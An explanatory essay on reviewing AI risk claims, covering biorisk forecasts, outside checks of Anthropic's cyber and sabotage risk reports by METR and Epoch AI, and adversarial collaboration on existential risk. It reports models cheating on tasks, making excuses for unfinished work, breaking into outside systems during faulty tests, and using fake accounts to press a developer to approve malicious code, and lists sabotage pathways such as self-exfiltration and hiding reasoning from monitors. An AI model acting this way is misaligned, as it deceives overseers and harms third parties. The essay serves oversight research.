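Forecasts made before an experiment show how much its result should surprise people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. If AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the estimate rose to 1.5%. With strong safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to about 0.4%. By these estimates, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

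Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute then had the test run on OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and found that the model had apparently matched them already.

The 1.5% figure also depended on other abilities, so the risk did not necessarily reach that level immediately. The experts presumably took a high test score as a sign that AI would be useful in a laboratory. But the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had access to o3 a few months later, and few of them finished the work.

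Experts had expected the test result to come later than it did, but they overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance, but the superforecasters' smaller errors are a reason to include a few good forecasters in a team of specialists.

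Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged, and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a sensible change given that the trial tested only one link and had low statistical power. The respondents' estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not be the only reason.

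### Checking a developer's claim of danger

In cybersecurity, outsiders have also tested a developer's claim that its own model was dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own systems. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating.

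Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities. An attacker has to do the first and then the second, so they are separate steps in the misuse pathway.

The evidence supported Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The review also explained why some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and on several tests the models scored too close to the maximum for a better one to stand out.

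The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were searching much harder than before. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the new model and how much from the credits.

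Epoch AI also reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools. This is a fair objection to the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap forward, but other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. Ordinary software could have many more undiscovered flaws. A better experiment would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same unchecked code and the same budget, then have experts judge the reported flaws without knowing which model reported them.

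Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that companies would have to fix flaws much faster if those abilities became widely available. The review therefore confirmed one part of Anthropic's claim but did not settle the other, which is more useful to a policymaker than a single verdict on whether the company exaggerated.

### From one link to the whole pathway

A test of one link measures how well people or models can do that step. The risk from the whole pathway also depends on whether anyone tries and whether every other step works, since the probabilities multiply. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Those figures come from before AI could help much, and they don't count people who considered an attack and gave up. But they show that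 a large improvement in one skill can start from a very low overall risk.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so it only roughly doubled even though novices with AI were five times as likely to succeed.

The forecasters may have reasoned that novices account for only part of the danger. Suppose 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% come from novices and the other 0.2 come from skilled attackers and laboratory accidents. If the novices' part grows fivefold and the rest stays the same, the total is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7%. This split is invented, but it matches the forecast. A review team can make the same calculation for its own threat model by identifying which pathways include the link the experiment tested.

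Researchers can also test several links together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks as well as single challenges. According to Epoch AI, it completed one simulated attack from start to finish in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Such a test is better evidence about a pathway than separate scores, because a model that passes each step alone may still fail to connect them.

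In the invented power-cut example, a simulation like this could test whether AI enables the intruders to break into the office network and reach the machines that control the grid. It could not show whether a criminal group would try, whether the operator's staff would stop the intruders in time, or how long the power would stay off. To assess those links, the teams would need police intelligence, drills with the staff and records of past blackouts.

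## Reviewing a developer's argument that loss-of-control risk is low

Experiments alone cannot show that people would keep control of an AI model, because a model with aims of its own might behave well whenever it recognised a test. A novice in a laboratory trial, by contrast, has no reason to hide what a model taught them. The developer therefore also has to make an argument about what the model can do, what it could hide and what aims it is likely to have, which other people can then challenge.

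*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's deployed models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, was very low but not zero. "Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and the nonprofit METR reviewed the argument in 2025. At the time, Anthropic knew of no similar document from another leading developer.

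### Nine pathways and three claims

Anthropic considered nine pathways, which METR lists in its review. In plain terms, the model might:

1. do safety research badly on purpose, across many projects
2. sabotage particular safety projects
3. plant flaws in code that a later misaligned model could use
4. corrupt the training data of later models
5. leak information to damage the company
6. copy itself out of the company and run on its own
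7. keep running inside the company without permission
8. sabotage research at other large AI developers
9. distort decisions in major governments.

Anthropic assessed what stood in the way of each pathway, and it also made three general claims that count against all nine:

- **Claim 1:** Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
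- **Claim 2:** On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- **Claim 3:** It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

To cause a loss of control, a model would usually need a harmful goal, the ability to hide it and the skill to act on it, so the risk would usually stay low if even one of the three claims were right. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if whatever makes Claim 2 wrong always makes Claim 3 wrong too, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

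### What METR asked to see

METR received a draft of Anthropic's report in August 2025 and based its final review on a version from late October. The public report contained test results, descriptions of safeguards and observations of how Anthropic's models had behaved in use. METR also read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal team's review and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It saw the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached a higher threshold for autonomy. Anthropic staff answered METR's questions in writing and on calls.

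Early in the process, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. The company had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal an ability, that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests, and that the company had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not publish the answers.

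The checklist uncovered at least one mistake. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of bad intentions. This reasoning is less trustworthy if training has pressured the model to make it look good. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in three of its models.

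This was probably the most useful result of the review, because it corrected a factual error Anthropic had made about its own model. A team that had read only the finished report could not have found the error. However, the method depends on the developer's honesty. METR acknowledged that its practices would not work against a company that tried to game the review.

### How METR graded the argument

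METR gave each main claim three ratings. "Analytical rigour" is whether the reasoning supports the claim. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and whether it could easily have supplied more. "Agreement" is whether METR believes the claim, given all the evidence it knows of. Because the ratings are separate, a reviewer can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion.

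METR also sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about one of the claims but doesn't overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue would probably change the key conclusion, and METR found none.

| Claim about Opus 4 | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
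| Its contribution to catastrophic risk is very low | Non-critical issues | Non-critical issues | Agree |
| Claim 1: unreliable at complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 2: cannot reliably hide its reasoning | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Claim 3: unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

METR also agreed that each of the nine pathways added little risk, but its final review listed three significant issues. Opus 4 might act on a bad goal without mentioning it in its visible reasoning, which would then give little warning. It might also recognise tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. And Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety projects or corrupting training data.

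The objections about hidden goals and test recognition are connected, because if the model can do simple reasoning about its situation without showing it, both Claim 2 and the tests behind Claim 3 are weaker. In the invented example, that moves the answer from 0.1% towards 1%. METR still thought hidden misalignment was unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and how limited Opus 4's abilities were. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on Claim 1.

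METR listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of its review, and 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the final version. Anthropic fixed many of the problems between the two versions. The drop is only a rough measure of improvement, because METR also added some new issues and settled others in conversation.

The internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, also accepted Anthropic's estimate while doubting some of the evidence for it. METR had read a draft of their review before finishing its own, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than a fully independent verdict would be. Organisers who want two independent opinions should have both teams record their verdicts before exchanging drafts. Anthropic reported that the two reviews led it to revise its threat models substantially and supported changes in how it trains models.

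### The same argument for a stronger model

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6, this time with eight pathways and four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more critical than the 2025 review, and listed METR as "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

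METR had seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in ways the tests had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating. But cheating is a fairly obvious fault, and if the tests missed it, they could have missed subtler ones.

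METR's main worry was again that the model could recognise a test. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 2% of models trained in a certain way have a dangerous goal, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would expose 90% of the dangerous models, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is:

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

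If most dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests expose only 30% of them, the chance is about 1.4%. The test result is clean in both cases, but the remaining risk is seven times as high in the second.

The model's limited abilities were also less reassuring than in 2025. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit was a survey of 16 of its employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, though it could not say how much. It also did not think such a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

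In the earlier example, where Claims 2 and 3 fail together, raising the chance that Claim 1 is wrong from 10% to 50% would raise the combined figure from 1% to 5%. A weak argument about hidden goals matters little unless the model might be able to carry out a complex plan.

Anthropic's private answers to METR settled some objections and complicated others. Anthropic said that one worrying test of Opus 4.6's ability to do suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more suspicious that Anthropic's other experiments contained uncaught mistakes.

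Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review. A second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered the revised version and dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR now fully agreed that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but it remained "uncertain" whether the model could hide them. METR recommends reading the first review, which covers Anthropic's original report. That is sensible, because the original is better evidence of how well the company reasons without help.

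METR also accepted the conclusion partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It would have been less confident without that record.

### Two reviews of automated research

AI models that do AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer check it properly. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

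Most of the problems were with another staff survey. According to METR, it had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because it was also supported by METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field.

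The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), covered the company's August report and drew on far more private information. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Such an objection can change what a company has to do even when both sides agree about the present danger.

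### Did review change the estimate?

In these four cases, METR accepted Anthropic's overall level of risk and criticised the route to it.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 is very low | Agreed | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | Agreed | Uncertain whether the model could hide misaligned goals |
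| Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, on other evidence | Inadequate |
| Risk from automated research by mid-July 2026 models is low | Agreed | The models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

The simplest explanation for METR's agreement is that Anthropic's conclusions were right. The models of 2025 and early 2026 were probably too limited to cause a catastrophe on their own, and a good reviewer should not invent a disagreement. But the review format would also hide many changes of mind. By METR's definitions, minor and significant issues do not change the conclusion, so a fall from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 and 3 could not have shown a change in the estimate. "Very low" also covers a wide range of probabilities. METR reported that one disagreement over Opus 4 had slightly reduced its confidence, and a reviewer could move from 0.01% to 0.1%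 without choosing a different phrase. If both sides had written down a probability before and after the review, readers could see whether either estimate had changed.

Anthropic raised one estimate in August 2026, changing its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document. The new report covered stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5, so the change is not evidence that reviewers had persuaded the company. The structure of the argument is better evidence of their influence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the argument's limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, an objection METR had been making since 2025. The report also argues separately that its threat modelling is adequate, which gives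 an attacking team a specific claim to challenge by proposing missing pathways.

### Incidents that came to light later

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. In each, an outside partner had built the test. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

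Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained the fourth case, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The January case had therefore happened before METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not know about it when it was reassured by weeks without a major incident. Its statement was still accurate, since it referred to public use, and the January case involved an early version in a faulty test. But a lack of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that people have searched for them. METR made nearly the same point in 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting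 incidents so that "not finding any" would be more convincing.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports another incident, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a test. Newer models behaved better when the institute and Anthropic examined the case, but the two disagree about why. The improvement might come from better training, or the newer models might have detected that they were being tested. METR raised this objection earlier, and a good test score cannot settle it.

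None of these incidents led to a catastrophe, and they do not refute an estimate that catastrophic risk is low. A year without a catastrophe is likely whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.01%. The incidents do more to weaken the argument behind the estimate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR had already noticed Opus 4.6 cheating and making excuses for incomplete work, and had correctly warned that similar behaviour might remain undetected.

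The incidents also fit poorly with the idea of a model patiently hiding a long-term goal. A model can cause trouble without such a goal if it breaks rules to finish its current task. An attacking team that focuses only on deep deception could miss this more ordinary danger, for which there is more evidence so far.

### Who controls access and publication

Anthropic has had some control over everything METR published about its risk reports. For the 2025 review, METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the text before publication. METR understood the check as a way to prevent leaks, and Anthropic changed nothing. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic had an explicit right to veto publication but did not use it. The only redaction was a rewording of one minor issue.

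A company's power to veto a review can mislead readers even when it doesn't use it, because it could publish favourable reviews and block the rest. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. A reviewer might also soften a draft to avoid a veto, which outsiders could not detect.

The veto still applied to the October 2026 review of the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check. A review like this can judge whether the reasoning follows from the evidence in the report, but it is unlikely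 to discover that the evidence is wrong. The 2025 checklist and the search for transcripts exposed errors because somebody went back to the original records.

That October, Anthropic announced a different arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and office space. Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, a Ukrainian news report, adds that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that the company encourages staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without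 revealing the content.

Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before Anthropic published the terms. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners. Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff, and quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

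Money is a smaller threat to an evaluator's independence than the need for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment, although it received free use of the company's models. METR states that several developers have given it access and free use of models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An organisation that studies the newest AI models would find it hard to work without such help, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

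Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's power, but the stronger charge that it cannot be a meaningful check is less consistent with the record. METR called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and later published its view that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold. A captured reviewer would probably have avoided both. Social ties could still affect which questions METR thinks of asking, and its published criticisms can't show what it overlooked. A second reviewer from a different professional circle would help more with that than stricter rules for METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also went beyond a single developer, with a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

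### The November assessment

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

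METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based the estimate partly on an index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

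Readers can examine the index, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors progress faster. METR was still free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it responded to the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table at least shows readers where the gaps are, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

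The private material sometimes differed from the public version in important ways. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private one, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out that it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

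A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the full report, and Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress subpoena it. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them. Legislators who read the full report in confidence could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. They would need technical advisers who had not worked on the assessment, because otherwise they would be asking METR to explain its own findings again.

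### How much evidence should the public see?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra says AI companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague to verify or disprove, so investigators should spend less time checking them and more time producing their own evidence, which other scientists can interpret for themselves.

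Cotra expects three benefits. AI companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they rarely manage through private channels. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help set safety standards. And the public could judge the evaluators. If METR publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company could hire a more lenient evaluator without anyone noticing.

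Anthropic answers that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company would rather give a few evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also has a safety argument for secrecy about research speed. If the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast to control, publishing what makes Anthropic's research faster could speed up its rivals too.

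Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of evidence. Cotra's case is strongest for test methods, incident records and descriptions of how well safeguards work, because other companies could use these to become safer. Anthropic's case is strongest for training methods. Evidence such as the company's internal forecasts falls between the two, because it could embarrass Anthropic or help competitors without teaching anyone how to train a model. Anthropic decides what to redact from this evidence and has a commercial reason to redact too much. The main protection against this is METR's right to criticise a redaction publicly. In the 2025 and Opus 4.6 reviews, METR found the redactions broadly reasonable, but the redactions were small and had little effect on its conclusions.

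Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, and notes that METR's investigation of an earlier incident at OpenAI left out its prompts and code. The November assessment fell much further short of Cotra's standard. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. More readers would help most with evidence like that. If Anthropic cannot publish it, it could give a second evaluator the same access and have the two evaluators write their estimates separately. A large gap between the estimates would show the public that the figure of "about twice as fast" depends on who reads the evidence.

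## Having opponents work together to find what would change their estimates

When two evaluators reach different estimates from the same evidence, publishing both doesn't explain why the evaluators disagree. Adversarial collaboration is a way to find out. The two sides agree on a question, design a test of it together and record their predictions before seeing the result, often with a neutral referee. Each side must also show it can describe the other's view fairly.

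The method comes from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman promoted it as an alternative to rival researchers attacking each other in print. The experiment about Linda and the feminist bank tellers came from one such collaboration. Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people estimate numbers of women instead of probabilities, and that earlier results depended partly on how people read the word "and". Kahneman disagreed, so the two agreed on wordings to test and predicted the results, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They still interpreted the findings differently afterwards, but they were arguing about the same data.

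Since no experiment can test whether AI will destroy humanity this century, opponents can instead look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change at least one side's estimate. A crux is most useful if its answer will come soon.

### The 2023 project on existential catastrophe

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a search for such cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* has since published the study. Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

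The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from an earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the group's first members.

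For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators joined most of the calls and stepped in when forum discussions turned combative. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

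Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement: the two sides had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the long run, or they disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

### Did they understand each other?

Critics of the earlier tournament often attributed the disagreement to misunderstanding, because they thought the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying. At the end of the new project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents had themselves. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, though three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

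Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first explanation in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the resemblance themselves. In a stricter test, independent readers would guess which summaries came from people who believed them. The sceptics also received most of the extra preparation. They were given a reading list on the dangers of AI, and most attended seminars with specialists in AI risk. The project therefore tested whether sceptics would become worried if they heard more of the case for concern, but it was a weaker test of whether concerned researchers would become less worried if they spent as long on the sceptical case.

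### What a crux is worth

To test the second explanation, the researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the probability of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

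They could do this because a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by the chance of each:

risk now = P(yes) × risk if yes + P(no) × risk if no

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with two invented people. One is concerned and puts the risk at 25%. This person gives some event a 20% chance, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it did not. The other is a sceptic at 1%, who also gives a crux a 20% chance and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Both sets of numbers balance:

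- **Concerned:** 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%
- **Sceptic:** 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%

A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If it doesn't, they have made a mistake. One sceptic told the others that there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that this meant the forecast was already too low, and multiplied it by ten. The same rule limits how likely a sceptic can think a large increase is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of evidence that would raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

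A good crux has to be reasonably likely to happen and make a real difference if it does. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in a single score, the expected improvement in a person's forecast. They used logarithms, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. When an answer moves someone from p to q, the improvement is:

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

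The value of the crux is the average of this figure over the two possible answers. For comparison, the researchers calculated the value of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. With natural logarithms, the concerned person's crux has a value of 0.029 and the oracle 0.562, so the crux is about 5% as valuable as the oracle. The sceptic's crux is about 9.5% as valuable. These percentages match those for the best crux that the median member of each real group had.

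A proposed crux can also have no effect on a person's estimate. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's data files, a sceptic called Eve put the risk at 3% and would have kept it there whether or not AI-driven cyberattacks became common and deadly.

### Why one answer rarely closes the gap

Suppose the same event is the crux for both invented people. If it happens, they move to 6.2% and 3.37%, and the gap between them shrinks from 24 percentage points to 2.8. If it does not happen, the gap grows to 29.3. Both think the event has a 20% chance, so the gap they should expect is:

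0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 = 24.0 points

This equals the gap they started with, as it would for any choice of numbers. Each person's expected future estimate equals their current one, so the expected difference between the estimates equals the current difference. This applies to the signed gap, the concerned estimate minus the sceptical one, which becomes negative if the sceptical estimate becomes the higher of the two. If they ignore the sign, the expected gap can only stay the same or grow.

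Two people can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. In another invented example, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would lower them to below 1% if it did not. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Almost their whole disagreement is about growth, so they will nearly agree by 2030 either way. Until then, each expects the convergence to come mostly from changes in the other's estimate.

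Rosenberg and colleagues looked for real cruxes like this by comparing every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. The best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. This question came first for 49 of the pairs. The median pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these answers:

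| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between Blake and Yael grows from 22.7 points to about 30 if evaluators find the abilities, and shrinks to about 19 if they don't. To weight these outcomes, the researchers used a probability of about 22% that evaluators find the abilities, which they got from the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds. On their logarithmic scale, resolving the crux removes an expected 5.35% of the disagreement, which they translate into a fall from 22.7 points to 21.5. Averaging the two gaps directly with the same weights gives 21.7 points, a fall of about 4.5%.

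The convergence depends on the compromise probability. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5% but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%, so Yael expects no convergence, while Blake expects Yael to come a little closer. Most of the hoped-for convergence comes from concerned people becoming less worried when evaluators find nothing, while the sceptics hardly move.

### What each side was waiting for

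The table gives median answers for six of the questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the rows need not balance.

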